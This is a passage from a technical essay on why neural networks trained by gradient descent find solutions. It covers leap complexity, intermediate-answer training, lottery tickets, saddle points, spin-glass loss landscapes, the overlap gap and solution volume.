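The leap extends this condition to functions whose terms add several bits at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define it by putting the terms in the most favourable order and counting how many new bits each one adds. The largest of these counts is the leap:

| Label | New bits added by each term | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
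| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 |

For a leap of L, they conjecture that SGD using each example once needs about

n^(L − 1) steps, or n steps if L = 1,

apart from logarithms and constants. At n = 100, a single intermediate term makes an enormous difference to the cost of learning a six-bit parity:

| Label | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for a linear method |
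|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| the full six-step staircase | 1 | 100 | 10¹² |

The work required grows as it does for the lock with uneven gaps between clicks, with the number of input bits, n, as the branching factor and the leap, L, as the longest gap. The match is closer for operations than for training steps. Each step updates about n weights per neuron, so a leap of L ≥ 2 takes on the order of nᴸ operations, roughly as many as trying every group of L bits in turn, as with sparse parity.

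In a simulation from the 2023 paper, the label depended on 14 hidden bits out of n = 100 input bits. It was the sum of four parities, taken over the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 hidden bits. The loss fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The network learned the first hidden bit in roughly n steps, the next two groups of four in about n³ steps each, and the last group of five in about n⁴. If we take those powers literally, learning the last group took about 98% of the training steps.

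The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for inputs drawn from a bell curve and labels made of nested terms, using a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, with limits on the size of the weights. For such inputs, repeated use of a variable counts towards the leap, so z³ − 3z has a leap of 3, the same as its information exponent. The leap accounts for every plateau in training, whereas the information exponent describes only the start. The formula assumes that training never reuses an example. With reuse, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n^(L/2) examples are enough for leaps of 2 or more.

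A small leap doesn't guarantee easy learning either, because it measures only how hard it is to find the relevant bits. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of all the hidden bits plus the parity of half of them. The sum reveals every hidden bit, so the leap is 1. The network still has to compute the parity, which may be hard if there are many hidden bits. The formula assumes that the number of hidden bits stays fixed as n grows.

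### Supplying the intermediate answers

A staircase label contains hints about its parts. For tasks without such hints, the training data can include the intermediate answers. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied the parity of a hidden subset containing half of the input bits. Their network predicts the parities of pairs of bits in the subset, then repeatedly combines the results in pairs until it reaches the final answer. During training, it receives the correct answers to the earlier steps before it attempts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing.

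With 32 input bits, 16 of them hidden, there are about 600 million possible subsets. The intermediate answers split this needle problem into 15 smaller ones, one for each step of the tournament. Each step combines two earlier values. There are 496 possible pairs at the first step and 1,035 at the last, so even an exhaustive search would test only about 11,000 pairs in total.

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn these parities in a polynomial number of steps if it is trained with the intermediate answers. An earlier theorem implies that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps without them. Wies and colleagues also trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate answers, but showed no learning without them after more than two million steps.

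At test time the network has to rely on its own intermediate answers, so one mistake can make the final answer wrong. But the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, each measured with correct inputs. If each of 15 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Parities with intermediate answers can be learned even faster in a setting designed for them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a one-layer Transformer that computes each intermediate parity from a weighted average of earlier values. A fixed function turns an average of 1 or −1 into 1, and an average of 0 into −1, so if all the weight is on the correct two values, the output is their product.

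At the start the m earlier values have equal weight. The part of the slope that distinguishes one position j from another is proportional to the average of

(correct answer) × xⱼ × (mean of the m earlier values).

Suppose the correct answer is x₁x₄. For j = 1, multiplying by x₁ leaves x₄ times the mean, which averages 1/m because x₄ is one of the values in the mean. The same happens for j = 4, and for every other position the average is zero. The gradient therefore identifies the correct pair immediately, and Kim and Suzuki proved that with teacher forcing a single update is enough to learn the whole parity. They also showed that when the model must build on its own intermediate results, the number of steps it needs grows only logarithmically if it uses extra data to check those results and blanks out the uninformative ones.

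Wies and colleagues extended these results beyond parity, proving that with enough intermediate answers, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Their proof treats the output of every logic gate in the calculation as a separate task. However, someone has to supply those answers. A teacher who can label every step of a hidden parity already knows which bits it depends on, so the difficult search has taken place outside the network. The parity proof also uses a number of intermediate answers proportional to n, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

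### The low-hanging fruit prior

If rewards for partial solutions speed up learning so much, training should favour solutions built from parts that are useful on their own. Vaintrob and Rimsky (2023) argue in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* that this is a general tendency of SGD. They describe a network as a collection of circuits, groups of weights that work together on some part of the task. At each stage, SGD finds the circuit that most easily reduces the loss. It then usually keeps that circuit and searches for the next one, even if a completely different solution would be simpler overall.

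The paper's main example compares two solutions with the same loss. One consists of two circuits that each need ten correct parameters and each reduce the loss independently. The other is a single algorithm with 20 parameters that is useless until all of them are right. If each parameter has an even chance of being right, blind guessing takes about 1,024 tries per circuit, or 2,048 for both, compared with about a million for the single algorithm. Although both solutions have 20 parameters, SGD is much more likely to find the two circuits because it can learn them in stages.

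SGD doesn't guess parameters blindly, and Vaintrob and Rimsky acknowledge that the difficulty of learning a circuit depends on more than its size. The leap formula lets us restate their argument without blind guessing. A label consisting of two separate ten-bit parities has a leap of 10, while a single 20-bit parity has a leap of 20. For n = 100, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ steps for the two ten-bit parities and 10³⁸ for the 20-bit parity. Neither is feasible, but learning in stages still takes far fewer steps when training uses gradients instead of guesses.

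The hypothesis competes with the idea that training favours simple solutions because they fill more of parameter space. It predicts that a network will often combine several shallow methods instead of finding one elegant algorithm, and that it will learn both solutions when a task has two that are equally difficult. Vaintrob and Rimsky tested the second prediction with images that each combined a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which was enough to identify the label. The network learned to use both at comparable rates.

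They then examined the loss landscape around the trained network. Moving the weights in certain directions disabled the pattern circuit and left the digit circuit almost unaffected, while other directions did the reverse. In both cases the overall loss rose noticeably, though only to about a tenth of the disabled circuit's loss. They had expected it to stay the same, since either circuit could perform the task.

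They explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose each circuit is certain of the answer for 90% of images and guesses among ten labels for the rest. With the standard classification loss, each guess has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so either circuit alone has an average loss of 0.23. If the images that are difficult for one circuit are unrelated to those that are difficult for the other, both have to guess for only 1% of images, and the combined network has a loss of 0.023. Learning the second circuit therefore still lowers the loss after the first has been learned. In the loss landscape, each circuit corresponds to a canyon that slopes down towards the point where both work. If the canyons were flat, SGD could stop after finding one.

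The experiment supports the claim that networks learn more than one solution, but it is weaker evidence that they do so greedily, because a network that improved both circuits together from the start would also end up with both. Vaintrob and Rimsky looked at the order of learning in a second network, trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). The network solves this task with several circuits based on waves of different frequencies. The circuits formed in sequence, but often two or three appeared at once or very close together. A purely greedy search would make such coincidences unlikely, and the researchers had no firm explanation for them.

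Under this prior, networks can still learn long sequential algorithms by repeatedly adding circuits that use the outputs of earlier ones. But the prior rules out, or at least makes unlikely, algorithms whose early parts have no use until the later ones exist.

### Skills that wait for one another

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a similar sequence, the "Domino effect", in which some skills start to improve just as others are complete, and offers another explanation for it. The paper proposes three models of the effect, each simpler and less realistic than the last. The first, the Geometry model, reproduces the effect. Interpreting this model in terms of resources leads to the Resource model, and simplifying that gives the Domino model. The paper uses the Resource model to study tasks composed of other tasks, and the Domino model to show the benefits of modularity.

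The resource interpretation matters for the comparison with a tree because a network can learn skills one after another even when they don't depend on each other. Suppose a network has two unrelated skills, one of which comes up 100 times as often in the data. Let a and b be the remaining errors in the common and rare skills, both starting at 1, and let the loss be ½(100a² + b²). The gradient is (100a, b), so at first training reduces almost only a. In the limit of small steps, the path satisfies a = b¹⁰⁰, so when the error in the common skill has fallen by 99%, the error in the rare one has fallen by less than 5%.

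If the training method keeps every step the same length, the rare skill speeds up once the common one is nearly learned, because the common skill no longer takes up most of each step. With an ordinary step size, the rare skill would improve at its own slow rate from the start, and the common skill would not delay it. A sequence of abrupt improvements is therefore not enough to show that training is descending a tree of dependent choices, since independent skills can produce the same pattern. One would also have to show that the later skill is harder to learn without the earlier one, as in the staircase experiments.

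### Do training runs branch?

In a tree, a searcher who has chosen a branch can't reach the leaves on other branches without going back. To test whether training similarly rules out other outcomes as it proceeds, one can copy a network partway through and finish training the two copies with the data in different orders. Frankle et al. and Fort et al. ran such tests on image classifiers in 2020, then measured the loss along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. The loss rose between copies that were separated early in training, which suggests that they had settled in different valleys, but rose little or not at all between copies separated later.

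This is good evidence that early training determines which region of parameter space a network ends up in. It doesn't show that the two valleys contain different methods of solving the task, since swapping neurons can produce a distant set of weights that computes exactly the same function. It also doesn't show that training involved a sequence of separate choices, since a ball rolling off a rounded hilltop ends up on one side through continuous motion alone.

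### Lottery tickets

Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, by contrast, a large network contains many candidate solutions from the start. In the experiment behind it, researchers train a network, keep only the largest weights (perhaps 1% to 10%), reset those to their starting values, and train the resulting small network on its own. It performs almost as well as the full one. A popular interpretation is that one of the many subnetworks was already fairly good at the task by chance, and that training just strengthened this "winning ticket" and suppressed the rest, which would make training more like choosing a leaf of a search tree than building a path to it.

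The essay *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and the discussion below it give reasons to doubt that interpretation. A random network may well contain a neuron that detects edges, but it is very unlikely to contain one that reliably detects dogs, because there are far too many possible functions of that complexity. Researchers have found subnetworks that perform well with untrained weights, but only after disconnecting them from the rest of the network. In the full network, the surrounding connections change what the subnetwork's neurons compute, so SGD has no dog detector to strengthen.

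Choosing which connections to remove is also a search. If a network had enough parallel connections of different strengths between every pair of neurons, deleting some of them could give each pair any total weight, and so turn the network into any circuit with the same number of neurons. The choice of deletions would then contain all the information about the solution, so it would be misleading to say that the solution had been in the network all along.

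The essay proposes a different definition of the tickets. If the weights change very little in training, the network's output is approximately its starting output plus a weighted sum of fixed functions, one for each weight, describing how the output responds to a small change in that weight. Training then only has to find the right coefficients, and the tickets are the possible combinations of these functions. Fitting the coefficients by least squares gives a bowl-shaped loss, so there are no branches to choose between. According to the discussion, models built this way generally perform slightly worse than the original networks on problems that aren't especially hard.

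However, this approximation cannot explain learning in stages, because it is a linear method whose features are fixed at the start. The intermediate terms of a staircase do not help it, but they do help a network that can change its features, since each term the network learns changes which terms gradient descent can find next.

One commenter in the discussion describes more usefully what the gradient does before any such discovery. Each weight belongs to many overlapping subcircuits, some helpful and some harmful, and its gradient reflects the balance of their contributions. A step therefore adjusts all the partial solutions at once, whereas a tree search has to abandon one option before trying another. SGD can strengthen two competing circuits for a while and end up using both, as it did with the digits and patterns.

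Progress is also less secure in a network than in a lock. Once a dial is right, the searcher can leave it alone, but SGD continues to change the weights of a finished circuit. Vaintrob and Rimsky suggest that when circuits have used up most of the available weights, training may overwrite an old circuit to make room for a more valuable one. They observed that the large circuits mostly survived to the end in small models and in models whose training stopped early. Estimates that add up the training needed for each stage rely on circuits surviving, because a network that loses a circuit it still needs has to repeat that stage.

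## Local minima, saddle points and random landscapes

A staged search works only if descent keeps moving, but gradient descent stops wherever all the slopes are zero. With a single weight, these flat points normally alternate between valley floors and hilltops, so about half are local minima, meaning points with no lower point nearby. Descent into the nearest valley will usually miss the deepest one. In the late 1980s and early 1990s this looked like a serious obstacle. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) that the small networks of the time trained unreliably, and that researchers turned to simpler methods with bowl-shaped losses partly for that reason.

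### The coin-flip argument

Another kind of flat point is the saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The earlier chain of multiplied weights, with only two links and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², has one at w₁ = w₂ = 0. Raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Every other flat point has w₁w₂ = 1 and a loss of zero, so descent may slow down near the saddle, but there are no bad minima.

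Near a flat point in D dimensions, one can choose D perpendicular directions so that the loss changes by approximately

½(λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … + λ_D·v_D²),

where vᵢ is the distance moved in direction i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. A positive curvature leads up and a negative one leads down, so the point is a minimum only if all D curvatures are positive. If the sign of each were an independent coin flip, the probability of that would be 2⁻ᴰ. This is one in four for D = 2, one in 1,024 for D = 10 and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for D = 100. On this reckoning, a descent in a large network would almost always have a way down.

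The argument is flawed, since it would rule out good minima as firmly as bad ones. It treats the curvatures as independent, but they all come from a single D × D table, the Hessian, which records how the slope for each weight changes as any weight changes. With two weights, the table has a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two places. Both curvatures are positive only if a and c are positive and ac is greater than b². Suppose the three numbers are drawn independently from bell curves centred on zero, with half as much variance for b as for a and c, which makes every direction in weight space equivalent. The curvatures are then s ± √(t² + b²), where s = (a + c)/2 and t = (a − c)/2. Since s, t and b have equal spread, the point (s, t, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and both curvatures are positive when it lies within 45 degrees of the positive s axis. That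 cone covers 14.6% of all directions, compared with the 25% that coin flips would give, and the discrepancy grows with more dimensions.

This correction alone makes minima even rarer, but the curvatures also depend on the loss at the flat point, which matters more. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) builds on a result by the physicists Bray and Dean about random landscapes with many dimensions. The curvatures of a large random Hessian follow a semicircle distribution, with most of them near the centre and almost none beyond a fixed distance from it. If the centre is at zero, half of them are negative. Bray and Dean showed that at a flat point the semicircle keeps its shape but shifts with the loss. At a high loss it includes many negative curvatures, and at the lowest point of the landscape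 all the curvatures are positive. Flat points with high loss are therefore almost certain to be saddles, and minima are common only near the lowest loss.

Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. They used Newton's method to find flat points of every kind, because it is attracted to saddles as well as minima. When the share of downward directions at each point was plotted against its loss, the points lay close to a rising curve. The distribution of curvatures was not exactly a semicircle, and many curvatures were close to zero. The theory therefore predicts the trend correctly for this network, though the flat points that Newton's method finds may not be representative.

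Curvatures near zero make saddles slow to leave. With a curvature of −0.01 and a step size of 0.1, each step increases the distance from the saddle in that direction by 0.1%. Growing from a millionth of a unit to one unit takes about 13,800 steps, during which the loss hardly changes and the network appears stuck. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature, which removes the delay but reverses the step wherever the curvature is negative. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the curvature's absolute value instead, and this outperformed the usual methods in some experiments on deep and recurrent networks.

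### A network as a random polynomial

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive a similar picture from the structure of a network. They start with an exact identity for networks of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of contributions from all paths between an input and the output. A path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it if every neuron on the path is on, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. Otherwise the path contributes nothing. The output is therefore a polynomial in the weights, with some terms switched off, and its degree H is the number of layers of weights.

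For example, a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has H = 3, with 20,100 weights and a million paths. To turn its loss into a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues make several assumptions:

- Every path has its own independent random input. In the real network, 10,000 paths share each input.
- Every path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs. In reality, the inputs and weights determine which neurons are on.
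- A network with only Λ distinct weights would do nearly as well, where Λ is the number of paths raised to the power 1/H. Here Λ is 100, so 100 values stand in for 20,100.
- These Λ values are spread through the network so evenly that every product of H of them occurs equally often.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Up to constants, the loss is then

Λ^(−(H−1)/2) × Σ X(i₁, …, i_H)·w(i₁)·…·w(i_H),

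where the sum covers every ordered choice of H weights and each coefficient X is an independent draw from a bell curve. This is the single-degree version of the spin glass in Subag's search, and mathematicians already knew a lot about its flat points.

The main prediction concerns a level that Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, call the floor. For large Λ it lies at a loss of −2√((H − 1)/H) per variable, the same level that Subag's method reaches, or about −1.633 for H = 3. Any flat point above the floor almost certainly has many directions leading down. The moving semicircle explains why. If the loss per variable is −u, the distance of the semicircle's centre from zero is u divided by 2√((H − 1)/H), as a share of its radius. For H = 3, this gives:

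| Loss per variable | Directions leading down from a flat point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.82 | 20% |
| −1.22 | 7% |
| −1.47 | 2% |
| −1.63 or lower | almost none |

The lowest point of the landscape is at about −1.657, so the minima occupy a band only about 1.5% of the total depth. At the bottom of this band, all the flat points are minima. Slightly higher, there are also saddles with one downward direction, then saddles with two, and so on up to the top of the band.

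The formulas that Choromanska and colleagues take from earlier work also provide a check on the coin-flip rule. For H = 3 and Λ = 1,000, they give an expected 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ or so flat points and about 560,000 minima, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. About one flat point in 10¹⁴⁵ is therefore a minimum, compared with one in 10³⁰¹ under the coin-flip rule. The rule underestimates the proportion of minima by a factor of 10¹⁵⁶, but its optimistic conclusion still holds in this model because nearly all the minima it misses are good ones.

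Getting below the floor takes exponentially long, because moving from one minimum to a deeper one means climbing a barrier whose height grows with Λ. Choromanska and colleagues argue that doing so would be pointless anyway, because the improvement is small and a lower training loss may not improve predictions.

### How well the spin glass describes a network

The theory agrees well with simulations of the spin glass itself. Sagun and colleagues ran gradient descent from 5,000 starting points at each system size. In small systems it stopped at widely scattered energies, some of them poor, but in large systems it nearly always stopped in a narrow band just above −1.633.

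The evidence from networks is weaker. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on small images of handwritten digits. After rescaling, test losses varied less in larger networks. The correlation between training and test loss also fell with size, from 0.76 to 0.41, which supports their view that searching for the lowest training loss is not worthwhile. But these networks had only one hidden layer, so H = 2. Sagun and colleagues note that with H = 2 the random polynomial has just 2Λ flat points, and its only minima are its two lowest points. Exponentially many nearly equal minima appear only when H is at least 3, so this experiment did not test for them.

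Sagun and colleagues also trained "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. A student at least as large as its teacher can copy it exactly, and reordering the neurons produces an enormous number of perfect copies, but SGD never found one. The training loss levelled off at 0.0170 for students of the teacher's size and 0.0168 for larger ones. Sagun and colleagues interpret this level as the students' floor. However, the teacher's outputs were probabilities, and if the students were trained with the standard classification loss, even a perfect copy would have a loss above zero wherever the teacher was uncertain. Some of the remaining 0.017 would then come from the teacher's uncertainty.

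Choromanska and colleagues say that some of their assumptions may be unrealistic. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extends the link with spin glasses to networks with skip connections, and *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extends it beyond ReLU neurons, but neither removes the central difficulty. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped trying to derive an explicit link and studies spin glasses as a manageable example of descent in many dimensions.

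Under the model's assumptions, the labels drop out of the calculation for one of the two losses that Choromanska and colleagues consider, because multiplying a symmetric random quantity by +1 or −1 does not change its distribution. The landscape is then statistically the same whether the labels follow a simple rule, a parity or a series of coin tosses. This is an especially serious problem because real training is very sensitive to this difference, so the model cannot explain why some tasks are easy and others hard.

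### Bad minima in small networks

Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, approached the question from the other side by constructing data sets that trap a network. Their simplest trap uses a single ReLU neuron, which has to fit five points:

| x | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron's output can stay at zero up to x = 3 and then rise with a slope of 1. This fits the last three points exactly and misses each of the first two by 3, for a total squared error of 18. No small change to the weights reduces this error. If the output instead rises to the left and fits the point at x = −1, the total is 14. To reach that solution, descent would have to move away from the exact fit at x = 4 and x = 5, and the loss would rise on the way.

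Świrszcz and colleagues also constructed a bad local minimum for a network with nine weights and smooth neurons. At this minimum, the network classifies only 40% of its ten data points correctly, although other weights achieve 80%. All nine curvatures there are positive. The example was surprisingly hard to construct, because most attempts left a direction in which the loss could still decrease. They had to run gradient descent on the data points themselves to make the gradient zero at a chosen setting of the weights. Bad minima therefore exist even in networks with smooth neurons, but the difficulty of constructing one suggests that they are uncommon.

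One kind of bad minimum exists in ReLU networks of every size. If the weights switch off all the neurons in a layer for every training example, the network outputs a constant, and small changes to the weights leave that layer off. Świrszcz and colleagues proved that this is a local minimum and that a better solution exists for almost any data set. Large networks therefore do have bad minima, and the useful claim is that training rarely ends up in one. For instance, if each neuron in a layer of 100 independently had a one-in-ten chance of being off for all the data at the start of training, the whole layer would be off with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

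Their experiments on a four-point classification problem also suggest that larger networks train more reliably. With two hidden ReLU neurons, gradient descent fitted all four points from 16% of random starts. With four neurons it succeeded from 66%, and with seven from 86%. Replacing gradient descent with Adam, a more aggressive method, made failure more likely in these ReLU networks.

### A long series of saddles

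A landscape can make gradient descent impractically slow without trapping it. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth landscape on which descent passes d saddles in turn before it reaches a minimum.

At the first saddle, the landscape falls in direction 1 and rises in direction 2. Each step moves the weights further along direction 1 and shrinks their displacement in direction 2 by a constant factor. At the second saddle, the landscape falls in direction 2, so descent has to rebuild the displacement it lost at the first. The longer it spent at the first saddle, the smaller the remaining displacement and the longer the second escape takes. If the upward curvature is L and the downward curvature is γ, the total time needed to leave each saddle is at least (L + γ)/γ times the total for the one before.

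Du and colleagues use L = 2.718 and γ = 1, so the factor is about 3.7. If leaving the first saddle takes 10 steps, leaving the tenth takes more than a million and leaving the twentieth about 7 × 10¹¹. Adding a small random nudge whenever the gradient is nearly zero restores some displacement in every direction, so each saddle takes about as long to leave as the one before. The search then reaches a minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d.

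Earlier results had shown that gradient descent from a random start almost always gets past saddles eventually, but the construction shows that this can take exponential time. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, argues that a landscape with just two dimensions can also cause an exponential delay. SGD's random batches add noise, but Du and colleagues expect it to suffer the same delay in the worst case unless that noise acts in every direction. They do not claim that the landscapes of real networks contain such a series of saddles, and they mention a matrix problem on which gradient descent stays away from saddles.

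### The overlap gap

Whether a search succeeds can also depend on how the good solutions are arranged. In a problem with the overlap gap property, any two good solutions are either very close together or far apart, with no pairs at intermediate distances.

A simple example is a system of 900 random equations in 1,000 unknown bits. Each equation states whether the sum of a random subset of the bits is odd or even, and the answers are chosen so that at least one solution exists. The system has about 2¹⁰⁰ solutions. If two of them differ in some set of bits, every equation must contain an even number of bits from that set. A random equation does so with probability ½, so for a given set, all 900 do with probability 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. There are fewer than 2⁸⁷⁸ sets of at most 300 bits, so with probability above 99.9999%, any two solutions differ in more than 300 bits.

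Such a gap defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data changes slightly. Suppose the data of a 1,000-bit problem is replaced one item at a time until none of the original remains, and that no solution at any stage differs from the algorithm's first answer in 100 to 300 bits. The last answer is independent of the first, so the two differ in about 500 bits. If each replacement changes the output by at most 50 bits, then at some stage the output must differ from the first answer by 100 to 300 bits, so it cannot be a solution. The algorithm therefore fails on at least one of these problems, even though they are all equally typical.

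The argument does not apply to unstable methods such as Gaussian elimination, which solves the 900 equations easily. Changing a single equation can alter hundreds of bits of its answer. Gradient methods that take a limited number of steps are often stable, so the overlap gap is more relevant to them.

### Rare solutions in dense clusters

Zecchina and Perrupato describe a puzzle about the binary perceptron, a single neuron whose N weights can each be only +1 or −1. It has to classify P random examples with random labels. For large N, solutions exist as long as P/N is below about 0.83. Almost all of them are isolated from other solutions, and exponentially many local minima trap simple searches. Yet several algorithms find solutions efficiently over much of the range of P/N where solutions exist.

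The explanation is that these algorithms do not pick solutions uniformly at random. When researchers recounted the solutions, giving more weight to those with more solutions nearby, they found dense clusters that the ordinary count had missed because they contain so few of the solutions. If a problem had 2⁵⁰⁰ isolated solutions and one cluster of 2³⁰⁰, a uniform draw would land in the cluster with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A local search could still find the cluster, because the score improves toward it over a wide area, which is not true of the isolated solutions.

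The clusters form around solutions with a large margin, which put every example well on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose a perceptron with 10,000 weights classifies 2,000 examples, and the weighted sum for each is at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero, on a scale where a typical sum has size 1. Flipping 25 randomly chosen weights changes each sum by about 0.1. The probability that all 2,000 examples stay on the correct side is more than 99.9%, so there are about 6 × 10⁷⁴ other solutions at that distance alone. Solutions with a large margin also tend to predict new examples better, because a small change to an input does not alter the answer.

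According to Zecchina and Perrupato, the densest clusters are connected until P/N reaches about 0.77 and then break into separate pieces. They report a conjecture that this break creates an overlap gap even among the clusters, making the problem hard between 0.77 and 0.83 although solutions still exist. If another perceptron supplies the labels, the corresponding thresholds are about 1.1 and 1.25. These figures come from physics methods that are not fully rigorous.

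The satisfiability problem also supports the distinction between typical solutions and accessible ones. In 3-SAT, each constraint lists three conditions on true-or-false variables, at least one of which must hold. Above about 3.92 random constraints per variable, the solutions split into exponentially many separate groups and greedy searches usually get stuck, although solutions exist up to about 4.27. An algorithm from the same research estimates how each variable is set across the groups, fixes the variables whose values are most consistent, and repeats. It solved problems with 100,000 variables at up to about 4.2 constraints per variable. But when each constraint involves many variables, the best known algorithms fail at far fewer constraints per variable than it takes to eliminate all solutions.

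### More weights than constraints

Adding weights can make solutions in these landscapes easier to find. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a network that passes its inputs through N fixed random neurons and then trains N output weights, each +1 or −1, to reproduce the labels of a simple teacher. When N is small, no setting of the weights fits the data. As N increases with the data held constant, solutions appear, but they are isolated or in disconnected clusters, and every algorithm the researchers tested fails to find them. With still more weights, the clusters merge into one large connected structure and the algorithms succeed.

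Random equations with continuous unknowns show one reason why. Suppose D weights have to satisfy n equations, Fᵢ = 0, where each Fᵢ is a random polynomial of fixed degree in the weights, and the loss is ½ΣFᵢ². The gradient of the loss is the sum of the n equations' own gradients, each multiplied by that equation's current error. Descent can stop at a non-zero loss only if these n arrows cancel. When n is much smaller than D, the arrows are nearly perpendicular, and no choice of errors makes them cancel. Random matrix theory gives the least possible length of their sum, as a share of the length it would have if one equation carried all the error. At a typical point this share is about 1 − √(n/D):

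| Equations per weight, n/D | Least share of the gradient that survives |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 1 | none |

A strong gradient at the start also means that a solution is probably close by. If n/D is below a constant that depends on the degree of the polynomials, descent reaches a loss of zero before the arrows have changed enough to cancel. That constant does not shrink as D grows, so a problem with a billion weights does not need a larger proportion of spare weights than one with a thousand. Bad flat points may still exist elsewhere on the landscape, but descent reaches a solution before it gets to them.

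For a network with one output, each training example gives one equation in the weights. Many image classifiers have more weights than training examples. Large language models usually train on more words than they have weights, so comparing the number of equations with the number of weights does not explain their success. A perfect fit also does not guarantee correct predictions, since a network with enough spare weights can fit random labels too.

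### Good minima with tiny catchment areas

The spare-weights argument concerns fitting the training data. Some landscapes are still hopeless if the aim is to find the rule behind the data, and a rapidly oscillating target shows why. Each input is a list of D random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and its label is the cosine of a weighted sum of those numbers, with hidden weights w*. A single neuron that outputs the cosine of a weighted sum can match the label exactly. The larger the norm of w*, the faster the label oscillates as the input changes.

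If w* and the neuron's weights are both much longer than 1, the average squared error is almost exactly 1 − e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the neuron's weights to w*. (There is an identical solution at −w*.) The slope towards the solution is then r·e^(−r²/2):

| Distance to the solution, r | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.999996 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

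Beyond a distance of about 5 from either solution, SGD would need batches of billions of examples to detect the slope through its noise. If w* has length 10 and D = 100, the regions within that distance of the two solutions fill less than 2 × 10⁻³⁰ of a ball of radius 10. Descent almost never starts in these regions, so it fails even though the landscape has no significant bad minima and the good ones are smooth and ordinary at close range.

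Cryptography provides a more general case. A computer with the secret key can evaluate a pseudorandom function quickly, but without the key, no efficient method can tell the function apart from a random one. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. A network can imitate any logic circuit, so some setting of its weights encodes the key and computes the function perfectly. But training cannot find that setting efficiently from examples. If it could, the trained network would predict outputs it had never seen. This is impossible for a random function, so the correct predictions would show that the function was not random.

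The 1/p rule implies that the solution's catchment area must also be tiny. If one random start in a million led descent to the right weights in a reasonable time, a few million restarts would break the function. Adding layers or neurons, or reusing the data, does not help as long as the total computation stays feasible. This conclusion is broader than the statistical query bounds for parity, because it covers methods that inspect single examples. But it depends on an extreme kind of target, which cryptographers design so that partial knowledge of the key gives no useful advantage.

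## How much of parameter space a solution fills, and whether training finds the largest

The size of a solution's catchment area determines how often descent from a random start reaches it. Measuring that area takes a lot of compute, because every starting point needs its own training run. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that work well on new data fill far more of parameter space than solutions that fit only the training data, and SGD usually finds the good ones because it is more likely to land in a large region. If this is right, we can predict the outcome of training by measuring the size of these regions, without tracing training paths.

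An equation from Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, shows exactly what the hypothesis claims. Let A and B be two regions where the training loss is low, such as one whose networks do well on new data and one whose networks do badly. Then

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = [V(A)/V(B)] × [d(A)/d(B)].

The solution volume V(A) is the probability that a random draw of the weights lands in solution A. The factor d(A) is the number of times more often training ends in A than a random draw does, so by definition training ends in A with probability V(A)d(A). The volume hypothesis claims that when two solutions are compared, the ratio of their volumes matters much more than the ratio of their d factors.

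### Volume under which distribution?

Changing the distribution of weights can reverse a comparison between two solution volumes. Suppose that one solution needs a weight between −0.1 and 0.1, while another needs it between 3 and 5:

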